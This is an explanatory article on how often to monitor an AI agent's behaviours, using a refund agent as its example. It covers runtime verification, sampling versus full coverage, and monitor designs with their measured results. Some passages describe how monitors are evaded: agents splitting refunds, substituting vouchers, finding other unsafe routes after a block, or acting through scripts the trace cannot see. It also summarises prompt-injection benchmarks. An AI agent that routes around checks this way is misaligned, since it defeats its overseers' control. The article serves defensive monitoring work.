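# How often to check each behaviour of an AI agent: continuous monitoring and sampling

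## What does "how often to check" mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a payment service, a database or an e-mail account. Because an agent acts on other systems, its mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them. An organisation that runs an agent therefore writes a specification of how the agent should behave. For each requirement, the specification can also state how often to check it, on what share of the agent's activity, and how quickly. These choices differ between requirements because a single leaked customer file does harm, while a slow reply matters mainly when slow replies become common.

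Suppose that an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, tells the payment service to return $40 and sends a confirmation. That task, from the request to its end, is one session. Each action on an outside system, such as the database lookup or the payment, is a tool call. The agent handles 50,000 sessions a day and makes eight tool calls in each, which comes to 400,000 tool calls a day, or between four and five every second around the clock. The shop's specification contains four requirements:

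- **Refund limit:** the agent makes no refund above $500 without recorded approval.
- **Privacy:** the agent sends no customer's personal data outside the company.
- **Correct resolution:** the agent resolves at least 95% of sessions correctly.
- **Reply time:** the agent sends 95% of its replies within 20 seconds.

To judge any of these, the shop needs a trace, the ordered record of what the agent saw and did in a session. It also needs a monitor, which is a program, model or person that reads the trace and judges whether the agent met a requirement. Much of this vocabulary comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that analyses running systems against stated properties. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a working-group report on that field, point out that the events a monitor can check depend on instrumentation, the mechanism that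 extracts them from the running system. If the shop's traces leave out the text of outgoing e-mails, checking more often will not reveal personal data in those e-mails.

The final answer alone is a poor substitute for the trace. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, notes that the final answer can hide loops, needless tool calls, or a correct result reached through an unsafe action. For example, the refund agent could send a customer a polite and accurate confirmation just after passing their address to an unrelated firm.

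The requirements also differ in how soon a monitor can reach a verdict. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a paper on auditing systems built on large language models, defines a requirement as a function that takes the sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns either a number or one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. One of its sample rules forbids transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation, which is the refund limit with a larger sum. A monitor can decide such a rule as soon as the agent proposes the payment, if the trace shows both the amount and any approval. It can tell within 20 seconds whether a single reply came in time. But it may be unable to tell whether the agent resolved a session correctly until the session ends, or until the customer writes again a week later to complain, and checking more often does not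 produce that verdict sooner.

### Coverage, interval, delay and depth

"We check privacy daily" could describe a program that searches all 50,000 sessions every night. It could equally describe an employee who reads five of them each morning. The phrase leaves four choices open:

- **Coverage** is the share of sessions or actions that a check examines. Full coverage means all of them.
- The **interval** is the time between one run of the check and the next.
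- The **delay** is the time from the start of a run to its verdict.
- **Depth** is how much of the trace the monitor reads and how thoroughly it examines what it reads.

Computer security specialists drew similar distinctions earlier. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) wrote *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* as guidance for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask organisations that sample to ensure sufficient depth and coverage, and they treat the frequency of monitoring as a separate decision. They also note that a security metric may combine data collected at different frequencies, so that some of the data is older than the rest.

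The shop can change any one of the four choices for its privacy requirement without changing the others. For example, it might start with an hourly check of a random 10% of the sessions that ended in the past hour. A program searches the outgoing messages in those sessions for patterns such as card numbers and telephone numbers, and the results are ready in five minutes. Each further row of the table changes one choice.

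| Privacy check | Coverage | Interval | Delay | Depth | Longest wait from end of session to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Pattern search in outgoing messages | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Wider coverage | 100% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Pattern search in outgoing messages | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Longer interval | 10% | 24 hours | 5 minutes | Pattern search in outgoing messages | 24 hours 5 minutes |
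| Longer delay | 10% | 1 hour | 6 hours | Pattern search in outgoing messages | 7 hours |
| Greater depth | 10% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Language model reads the whole trace | 1 hour 5 minutes |

Full coverage raises the number of sessions examined from 5,000 to 50,000 a day. It catches leaks that the sample would have missed, but it doesn't produce verdicts any sooner. With the daily run, the program still examines 5,000 sessions a day and should find about as many leaks as before, but it finds them later. If a faulty update makes the agent leak data in session after session, the agent completes about 2,300 sessions during a 65-minute wait and about 50,000 during a one-day wait. The longer delay has a similar effect, but in this case the runs start on time and their results sit in a queue, perhaps because the shop buys cheaper computing that way.

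Depth changes which violations a monitor can recognise. Suppose the agent tells a parcel firm that a customer is recovering from surgery and cannot come to the door. That message contains no card number or telephone number, so the pattern search misses it at any coverage and any interval. A language model that reads the whole trace might notice it. To keep the delay at five minutes with this slower model, the shop would have to run more copies of it in parallel. With a fixed budget, changing one of the four choices therefore limits the others, although a specification still lists each one separately.

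### Events, clocks and blocking

Many checks run in response to events rather than at set intervals. An event-driven check might run when the agent calls the payment service, a session ends, a customer complains, or the shop installs a new version of the model. A clock-driven check runs each time a set interval passes. A check on every payment call runs more often as the shop's traffic grows, while an hourly check runs 24 times a day regardless of traffic.

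A check triggered by an event doesn't run if the event never happens. If the shop measures reply time only when a reply goes out, a session in which the agent hangs and never answers produces no measurement, so the statistics leave out the worst failures. The monitor needs a timer that starts with the customer's message and records a late reply if 20 seconds pass without an answer.

Both kinds of check already supervise agents that write software. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding such agents, describes a system called LivePlan that compares proposed actions with patterns of severe misbehaviour, such as repeating the same actions in a loop or skipping a phase of the work without authorisation. When an action matches, LivePlan blocks it and calls a language model to write guidance, and the agent then proposes something else. Someone has to adapt these rules by hand for each new agent. Other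 monitors avoid that work by having a language model read the trace while the agent continues. Inspecting only once every fixed number of steps also limits cost. Counting steps works much like using a clock here, because the inspection happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Cadence* criticises this design for giving a healthy agent the same amount of supervision as a misbehaving one.

LivePlan's rule check is a blocking check, which must pass before the action takes effect. The step-by-step inspection is an after-the-fact check on any action the agent completes before the verdict arrives. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) places such designs on a spectrum. At one end, the system and its monitor proceed in lockstep, which gives the monitor great control over the system but may reduce efficiency. At the other end, they run independently, so the monitor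 hardly disturbs the system but detects violations later and is less able to prevent them.

Even a fast check is not blocking if the action goes ahead before the check finishes. A monitor that reports an unapproved $900 refund two seconds after the payment is quick, but the money has already left the account. Alamdari and colleagues separate three activities: auditing old logs, monitoring an agent as it runs, and intervening to change its inputs or replace its outputs before a predicted violation occurs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report on human oversight of agents, similarly divides oversight into post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. A clock-driven check can block too, as it would if the shop held all refunds above $500 in a queue and released them after an hourly review. Customers would wait up to an hour longer for their money, plus the time the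 review takes. How long a check can take and still be useful depends on the harm that can occur in the meantime.

### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who want a requirement checked very often tend to ask for continuous monitoring, but "continuous" has at least three meanings. In runtime verification, it most naturally means that the monitor examines every event. Ahrendt and colleagues describe how a monitor that runs alongside a system checks its execution "letter by letter" against the required property. A second meaning is near real time, which requires only a short wait for the verdict. A dashboard that refreshes every minute is continuous in this sense even if it draws on 1% of sessions. The nightly program that searches all 50,000 sessions is continuous in the first sense but not the second, because it examines every event but runs only once a day.

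The third meaning, the official one in US government security, is much looser. Dempsey and colleagues define "continuous" in a footnote as at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions, and add that data collection always takes place at discrete intervals, however short. A yearly check can therefore qualify. In one of their examples, an organisation tracks the devices on its network with information that might change daily, alongside connection policies that it probably reviews at most once a year. *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's reproduction of a control from a later catalogue of federal security controls, keeps the definition and notes that different types of controls may need different frequencies.

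The looser definition suits things that exist all the time, such as a firewall's settings, which nobody can inspect at every instant. An agent's activity, however, consists of separate tool calls, and a monitor can examine all 400,000 of them without measuring anything in between. Continuous monitoring of an agent can therefore be defined more strictly, and here it means a check with full coverage that runs as the agent acts, which combines the first two meanings. A shop that used the security definition could promise "continuous monitoring" of its refund limit and keep that promise with a weekly review.

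Practitioners have noticed the ambiguity. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) collects the problems that people in the field consider unsolved. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. The team sorted statements from both sources by theme. The report's definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", and the quotation marks around "continuous" are in the original.

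Rao and colleagues list the right monitoring frequency, or cadence, as an open question. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether events, the passage of time or both should determine when to check, and how often to evaluate a system again after its release. The organisers worked from notes and kept the speakers anonymous, so the quotations are near-verbatim and readers can't tell how many people shared a given doubt. They do show that specialists from government, industry and research had no agreed rule in 2025.

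They can learn only a limited amount from published experience. Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool in 78 sources. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation and 24 describe tests run offline or under controlled conditions. Only nine include an evaluation in live production, where a shop would learn whether an hourly check finds its leaks soon enough.

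## Why are some requirements checked at every action and others sampled?

One unapproved $900 refund breaks the shop's refund limit, however well the agent behaves for the rest of the day, so a monitor has to examine every payment to be sure of catching it. The shop also requires the agent to resolve 95% of sessions correctly. With 50,000 sessions a day, the agent can get 2,500 of them wrong and still meet that requirement, so a sample of sessions may be enough to judge the resolution rate. The choice between checking every action and sampling also depends on how much harm a violation does and whether anyone can undo it.

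### What one session can settle

Computer scientists have an exact definition for requirements of the first sort. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if the following holds for every run σ:

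If σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any way the run could continue. This means every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. The refund limit fits this definition because once the agent has paid out $900 without approval, every possible continuation of the session contains that payment, even if the customer sends the money back.

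Alpern and Schneider contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which say that some "good thing" eventually happens. "The agent pays every refund it owes" is a liveness property. Checking it more often cannot reveal a violation, because at any moment the agent could still pay later. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that must eventually pay a valid invoice, and complies whether it pays at once or months later. Adding a time limit turns such a requirement into a safety property. If the agent must pay every refund it owes within five days, a monitor can report a violation when the fifth day ends.

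Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), examines which rules a monitor can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor judges one run at a time, has no information about future steps and must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proves that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects any attempt to send. If it received only a random tenth of the steps, it would usually miss the file read, stay in its starting state and let the message through.

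The monitor can provide full coverage without processing all 400,000 tool calls, because Schneider's monitors can ignore steps that would leave their state unchanged. For the refund limit, only approvals and payments matter, but the rule has to include every route by which money can leave. If the shop checks only card payments, the agent can still issue a $900 gift voucher. It can also make two $450 refunds on the same order, each under the limit. *RATION* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, describes a monitor for this kind of case. It intercepts every proposed tool call, adds the call to a running total and blocks it if the new total would exceed an explicit limit. The monitor cannot just sample the calls, because the total would then be too low.

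Rate requirements, by contrast, apply to a set of traces rather than to each trace separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such requirements hyperproperties. One of their examples is a limit on mean response time over all runs, where whether one delay is acceptable depends on all the others. Another is the share of requests that a system serves within a specified time, which is the form of the shop's reply-time requirement. Out of 100 replies, five can be late without breaking that requirement, but a sixth late reply breaks it, even if it is no later than the other five.

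Even a rate requirement can be a safety property, depending on what counts as one trace. If the shop treated a whole day of 50,000 sessions as one trace, the 2,501st wrong resolution would break the 95% requirement for that day, and no later success could repair it. But the violation would still consist of 2,501 separate failures, so overlooking a few would hardly change the estimated rate. Overlooking one unapproved refund can change the verdict on the refund limit from "violated" to "satisfied". A sample can prove that the agent broke the limit but not that it kept it, and a random 10% of sessions will miss nine in ten violations on average.

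Some hyperproperties are unsuitable for sampling too. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) includes requirements on information flow among those that nobody can judge from individual runs. Suppose the refund agent asks a parcel firm for an afternoon collection only when the customer's file mentions a medical condition. No message contains personal data, yet the firm could learn who is ill by comparing its collection times. A monitor that examines sessions one by one will not find this leak, even if it checks every session. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop information flow enforce a stricter rule, and stricter rules can forbid harmless behaviour. For example, a ban on sending after reading would stop every ordinary session, because the refund agent reads an order and then sends a confirmation in each one.

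"Safety property" is a term of logic and does not mean "safety-critical". Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include first-come-first-served, where the "bad thing" is serving someone out of turn. If the refund agent does this, a customer waits a little longer. "The agent never misspells a customer's name" is also a safety property, and the shop could reasonably check it in a sample of 200 sessions a week. A requirement's logical form determines what it takes to be certain that the requirement holds. How much effort the shop should put into reaching that certainty depends on the harm a violation would cause.

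### Severity and reversibility

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the expected loss from a given kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Suppose the agent attempts an unapproved $900 refund in one session out of 10,000, or five times a day, and the shop never recovers the money. Without any check, the shop loses $4,500 a day. A blocking check reduces the formula's second factor, because most attempts no longer become payments. A nightly review of 10% of sessions finds one of these refunds every two days on average, after the money has gone. The review can still lead the shop to the fault behind the refunds and so make future failures less likely. If the shop could reverse the payments the next morning, a nightly review of all sessions would also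 prevent most of the loss.

The most detailed public guidance on these features for agents is Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), a report from a non-profit organisation whose authors work in universities, companies and civil society. It names three factors that increase the need for reliable detection while an agent is acting:

- **Stakes:** how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to sensitive personal or financial data counts as high stakes, as does work that affects someone's health. Scheduling and summarising count as low.
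- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can correct a failure after the action. The report lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses and combines tools freely, or that keeps a memory between sessions, can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed set of tools and steps.

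As these factors increase, the report recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

By these criteria the refund agent needs close monitoring, since it handles personal data, moves money and sends messages. But the tables describe agents and their actions, and an agent that moves money also has requirements about politeness and speed, so the shop has to apply the criteria again to each requirement. The tables also don't specify how to combine the factors. For example, a $40 refund and a $40,000 transfer are both irreversible financial transactions. Srivastava does give a rule, which classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible. Taken literally, this puts a misspelled confirmation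 e-mail, which can't be unsent, in the same class as a leaked customer file. It seems more sensible to require full coverage when harm is both serious and hard to undo. Neither framework comes with evidence that organisations following it have fewer incidents, and Srivastava says that no part of *R-BED* has been validated empirically.

Srikumar and Nguyen (*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, 2026) argue for the same approach at the level of whole companies. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. They claim that engineering budgets currently decide how heavily each agent is monitored, but offer no data for this.

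### Four cases that do not fit the simple rule

The simple rule "check safety continuously and sample performance" works for the refund limit and for correct resolution, but it leads to poor choices in several other situations.

Reply time is normally a measure of performance, but when an agent answers an emergency line, a caller who waits three minutes may die. If the line receives 1,000 calls a day, a requirement to answer 95% of them within 20 seconds permits 50 late answers a day and sets no limit on how late they are. The operator therefore needs to set a limit for each call and time every call. Even then, a monitor can't enforce the limit as it would a ban on large refunds. Schneider explains that a maximum waiting time is a safety property, but that a monitor enforces rules by stopping the program, and it cannot stop time. A monitor could enforce a limit on the number of steps, but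 halting the agent after its tenth step doesn't help the caller. A more useful check acts before the time limit, for example by passing the call to a person after 10 seconds of silence.

In medicine, the quality of an answer can affect safety. Suppose an agent answers 50,000 questions a day about medicines and gets 99% of them right. That rate would be excellent for a shop, but it leaves 500 wrong answers a day, and some of them might concern a dose. "The answers are correct" is therefore both a safety requirement, which calls for a check at every action, and a quality requirement, which can be sampled, so it helps to divide it. A program can check that the agent never recommends more than the maximum listed dose by comparing every answer with a table of doses before the patient receives it. Clinicians can judge from a sample how often the explanations are clear and complete. Neither check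 is suited to some dangerous mistakes, such as recommending a normal dose to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. For those, the clinic needs further per-action rules or has to prevent the agent from answering the question.

Other safety judgements require an expert every time. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible violation, a reviewer must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, which requires knowledge of the field. If each case took an expert ten minutes, 50,000 cases a day would occupy more than 1,000 experts working eight-hour days. Experts therefore cannot review every case, even though the harm is serious.

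A common response is to run a check that needs little computing on everything and send only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the AI company Anthropic used this design for the classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' outputs, and reduced the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. However, nobody examines a case that the first check passes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives an idea of how often a failure could be missed this way. It tested monitors that read only simple measurements from each step, on 2,823 agent runs. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitors missed 29% of failures. The failures in the test included loops, tool errors and invented results. A discriminatory refusal might be harder to detect, because the agent can reach it in the usual number of steps without any error. It may not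 be visible in a single case, since discrimination often appears only when someone compares how the agent treated similar clients.

The bank therefore also needs experts to read a random sample of the unflagged cases. Alternatively, it can let the agent approve clients but leave every refusal to a person, which limits expert work to the cases where this harm occurs. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restricting agents matters, but they object to doing it instead of monitoring, because restrictions alone only protect against failures someone has predicted. That is a good reason to keep the sample even after the bank stops letting the agent refuse clients.

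Reply time in the refund agent is the opposite case. It is worth checking for every reply, although a late reply is only a minor nuisance and so would be sampled under the simple rule. The trace already contains the time of each message, so a program can calculate every reply time with very little computation. The shop then knows the exact share of late replies and can look at small groups, such as customers who wrote in Polish on a Sunday night, for whom a sample might contain only two or three sessions. The same reasoning can favour sampling at higher volumes. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams came to log, for instance, one packet in 1,000 because even simple records became too expensive.

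### The questions that decide

The simple rule fails in these cases because it relies on a label. Five questions about the requirement work better: whether one action can violate it or it concerns a rate, whether anyone can undo the harm, how rare violations are, whether a check can reliably detect them, and what resources the check requires.

The first two questions determine how much a missed violation matters. If violations are rare, the shop may need to check every session even when the requirement is a rate. Suppose the shop wants fewer than one session in 100,000 to end in a legal complaint. At that rate, a daily sample of 500 sessions would contain such a session about once in 200 days, so the shop has to count complaints across all sessions. Reliability matters most for checks that block actions. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of 50,000 confirmation e-mails a day, 500 customers a day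 don't receive one. Cost comes last because a cheap check is worth running on everything, while an expensive one is justified only if the harm is serious. When the harm is serious and no check is both reliable and affordable, the remaining options are to take the action away from the agent or require a person's approval.

For the shop's four requirements, the answers look like this:

| | Refund limit | Privacy | Correct resolution | Reply time |
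|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action or a rate? | One action | One action | Rate | Rate |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Seldom | No | Usually, by reopening the case | No, but the harm is slight |
| How rare is a violation? | Rare | Rare | Common, up to 5% allowed | Common, up to 5% allowed |
| Can a check decide reliably? | Yes, from the amounts and the approval record | Partly, since free text is difficult | Only with careful reading, sometimes days later | Yes, from the recorded times |
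| What does the check cost? | Almost nothing | Little for a pattern search, more for a language model | Several minutes of an employee's time per session | Almost nothing |
| **Result** | Blocking check on every payment | Blocking check on every outgoing message, plus a sample that people read | Random sample | Measurement of every reply, after the fact |

Privacy is the hardest of the four requirements to check. A leak could do enough harm to justify checking every message, but a pattern search will miss the message about a customer's surgery, and a language model may miss it too. People read a sample of messages to learn what kinds of leak the automatic check misses, so that the shop can improve it. They will catch only a small share of the leaks this way. If the shop considers the remaining risk too high, it can limit the agent's messages to outside firms to a fixed form with an order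 number and a collection time. A program can check such a form far more reliably than free text, although it would still miss a pattern hidden in the collection times.

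## How does a check on every action work, and what does it miss?

The refund limit is the easiest of the shop's four requirements to check at every action, and its monitor can be a small program between the agent and the outside systems. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, five steps follow:

1. **Intercept.** The software that runs the agent passes the proposed call to the monitor before the payment service receives it.
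2. **Translate.** The monitor turns the call into an event with a type and named values, such as "refund, order 7731, $900". Two payment tools may write the same refund differently, and the event removes that difference.
3. **Evaluate.** The monitor works out which of the rule's conditions are true. For the refund limit, it adds the proposed amount to earlier refunds on the order, compares the total with $500 and looks for a recorded approval.
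4. **Advance.** The results move a state machine, which is a short list of situations with rules for passing from one to another.
5. **Decide.** The monitor allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a system called ContrAgent that works this way. They write rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In that notation, the shop's rule for one order is:

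(¬large U approval) ∨ G ¬large

Here "large" means a refund that takes the order's total above $500, ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The agent makes no large refund until an approval arrives, or it never makes one. A standard procedure converts such a formula into a state machine. For this rule, it has three states:

```
+-------------+    approval recorded     +----------+
| No approval | -----------------------> | Approved |
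+-------------+                          +----------+
  |   total up to $500:                    any refund:
  |   allow, stay here                     allow, stay here
  |
  |   total above $500
  v
+-----------+
| Violation |   block or escalate
+-----------+
```

The monitor keeps one copy of this machine for each order, along with the order's running total. It has to read the approval from the approval system's own records, because otherwise the agent could release a payment just by claiming that a manager had agreed. A stricter version would also compare the total with the amount the manager approved.

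In the two sessions below, a customer wants $900 back for a broken television.

| Call | Compliant session | State and verdict | Violating session | State and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Look up order, returns policy and delivery record | No approval; allow | Look up order, returns policy and delivery record | No approval; allow |
| 4 | Request approval for $900 | No approval; allow | Refund $450 | No approval, total $450; allow |
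| 5 | Read approval record: granted | Approved; allow | Refund another $450 | Total would be $900; **block** |
| 6 | Refund $900 | Approved, total $900; allow | Request approval for $900 | No approval, total $450; allow |
| 7 | Mark order as refunded | Approved; allow | Read approval record: pending | No approval; allow |
| 8 | Send confirmation | Approved; allow | Tell customer that the rest awaits approval | No approval; allow |

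The monitor catches the second $450 payment by keeping a running total. Because the blocked payment never took place, the monitor removes it from its record and the total returns to $450. ContrAgent also sends the agent a short message with the rule and the missing step, so the agent can ask for approval instead of proposing the same payment again. If the shop runs the same machine on an old log, it is too late to block the payment, so the machine enters "Violation" and stays there.

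Checking every call takes little computing. The monitor stores its current state instead of rereading the trace, so checking a call takes no more computing in a long session than in a short one. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.16 milliseconds per call in one laptop test. At that speed, the shop's 400,000 daily calls would need about 64 seconds of computing.

### Four designs and their results

AgentSpec (2025), a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, gives each rule a trigger, conditions and a response. A proposed refund would trigger the rule for the refund limit. If the total was above $500 and had not been approved, the response would be to refuse the refund. People usually write these rules by hand for each kind of task.

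Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, start instead from the documents that come with an agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A language model translates the documents into rules. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the rules with the recorded events. The refund limit would become:

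for every event e: large(e) ⇒ there is an earlier event e′ with approval(e′) and order(e′) = order(e)

A trace that contains a large refund with no earlier approval for the same order contradicts this statement, and the solver identifies which refund caused the contradiction. The language model drafts the rules but is not used to decide whether a trace breaks them.

Both designs, like ContrAgent, respond to an action that would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another in recorded runs. From these frequencies it estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

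Suppose that in 100 of the shop's recorded sessions a customer asked for more than $500 before anyone had approved it, and in 20 of them the agent paid without approval. The estimated probability of staying safe is then 0.8. A monitor that intervenes whenever this probability is below 0.9 would intervene in every such session, although the agent would have behaved properly in four out of five. Prediction therefore adds little for the refund limit, because the shop can block the payment itself. It is more useful when blocking the last step would be too late, as when a car is already too close to brake in time.

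| System | Test | Violations | Effect on acceptable behaviour | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 152 recorded runs with skills, tested by Li and colleagues | Caught 34 of 72 | Flagged 12 of 80 acceptable runs | Not given |
| VIGIL | The same 152 runs | Caught 69 of 72 | Flagged 8 of 80 acceptable runs | 4.38 s per run, including 0.27 s for the solver |
| ContrAgent | 280 customer-service tasks | Safe on 98% of forbidden tasks, against 32% without a monitor | Completed 90% of permitted tasks, against 91% | 0.135 s per task |
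| ProbGuard, warning the agent | Simulated household tasks | Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1% | Completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7% | Under 50 ms per decision |
| ProbGuard, halting the agent | Simulated household tasks | Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 2.6% | Completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 10.4% | Under 50 ms per decision |

Only AgentSpec and VIGIL were measured on the same test, which VIGIL's developers ran. They chose runs in which violations often depend on the order of several steps. They also tested both systems on cases where a single action usually reveals the violation, and there AgentSpec caught 96.7% and VIGIL 99.3%. The large difference in the table therefore applies to rules about sequences, and would probably be much smaller for a simple ban on one kind of call.

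Xiao and colleagues also tested two obvious alternatives to ContrAgent on the same tasks. When they put the company's procedure into the agent's instructions, the agent was safe on 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. When a second language model judged every call, safety rose to 98%, but completion fell to 24% because the judge blocked so much legitimate work. With a weaker model as the agent, written instructions kept it safe on only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent's figure stayed at 98%. These are strong results for a program that makes no judgements. However, the benchmark supplied its procedures in a structured form that is easy to convert into rules, and most companies' policies are ordinary prose. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software.

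ProbGuard's short delay in the household test depends on calculating the probabilities in advance. Without stored results, each decision took about 430 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues also tested it on a driving simulator, whose driving software is not a language-model agent, and it added about 100 milliseconds. With the threshold at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. A warning of a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful, but raising the threshold was not an easy fix, because the false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable behaviour that a monitor flags) rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Each model was built from only 30 recorded runs, while the statistical guarantee the system can offer would have required between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving test.

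Blocking a bad action also doesn't ensure a good outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of agents that carry out transactions. Monitors in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent's results look far better, but its test measured completion on permitted tasks and safety on forbidden ones, so it doesn't directly contradict this result. The 5% figure comes from a single study, so it is hard to know how general the problem is. The shop can check for it by tracking what its agent does after each block. An agent that cannot pay $900 might ask for approval, or it might get around the block by offering the customer a $900 voucher.

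### General rules and false alarms

A few general rules would take less work to write than rules for every task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five. Each requires prior approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or operating and configuring a device. The paper applies these rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks, not to live agents. In AgentDojo, attackers try to divert an agent from its user's task. STAC contains 483 recorded attacks whose tool calls mostly look harmless individually. R-Judge contains 571 agent records, of which 301 are unsafe.

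The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. At that rate, the refund agent would have nearly 15,000 flagged sessions a day. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing cases to review but not for blocking. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7%, at that call. A blocking check might have prevented the harm in both groups, although we can't tell from a replay what the agent would have done next.

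Most of the false alarms came from gaps in the traces. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction and then leaves the agent to work, so the traces contain no approvals. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore never true, and the rules flagged every risky type of action. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also move money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results. If the shop's traces left out approvals, the refund limit would fail in the same way, and the monitor would block every refund above $500.

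Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms by changing the payment rule so that it fired only when the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. On banking tasks, the rule's false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 24%, and its detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 such runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

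ContrAgent did better on AgentDojo with rules that contained still more information about each task. In a replay of GPT-4o's runs, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1% and interrupted only one ordinary task that the agent would otherwise have completed. But Xiao and colleagues took part of ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions. A shop has no reference solutions, so it would have to build the list from its orders and contracts.

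### Why full coverage is not full detection

Coverage determines which actions a monitor examines. The miss rate, which is the share of real violations that the monitor passes as acceptable, determines what it finds among them:

share of violations found = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

With full coverage the first factor is 1, so the result depends only on the miss rate. That rate can be close to zero for the refund limit but is likely to be much higher for privacy.

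One reason is that actions can bypass the channel the monitor intercepts. In one of VIGIL's three misses, the agent ran a script that packed a file into an archive and deleted the original without the integrity check the policy required in between. Li and colleagues explain that both steps happened inside the script, so the trace contained only the call that started it. Similarly, in 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, the harm was in the text of the agent's reply.

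Money leaves the shop through a few services, so the shop can close most such gaps there by setting those services to reject any request that the monitor has not passed. But personal data can leave in any text the agent writes, including a web search, a file name or the comment field of a collection request. The shop would have to intercept each of these channels, and it may not think of them all.

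The conditions are also harder to evaluate. Checking whether $900 exceeds $500 takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether a text discloses personal data can depend on its meaning and its recipient. The parcel firm needs a customer's address to collect a kettle, but sending the same address to a market research company is a leak.

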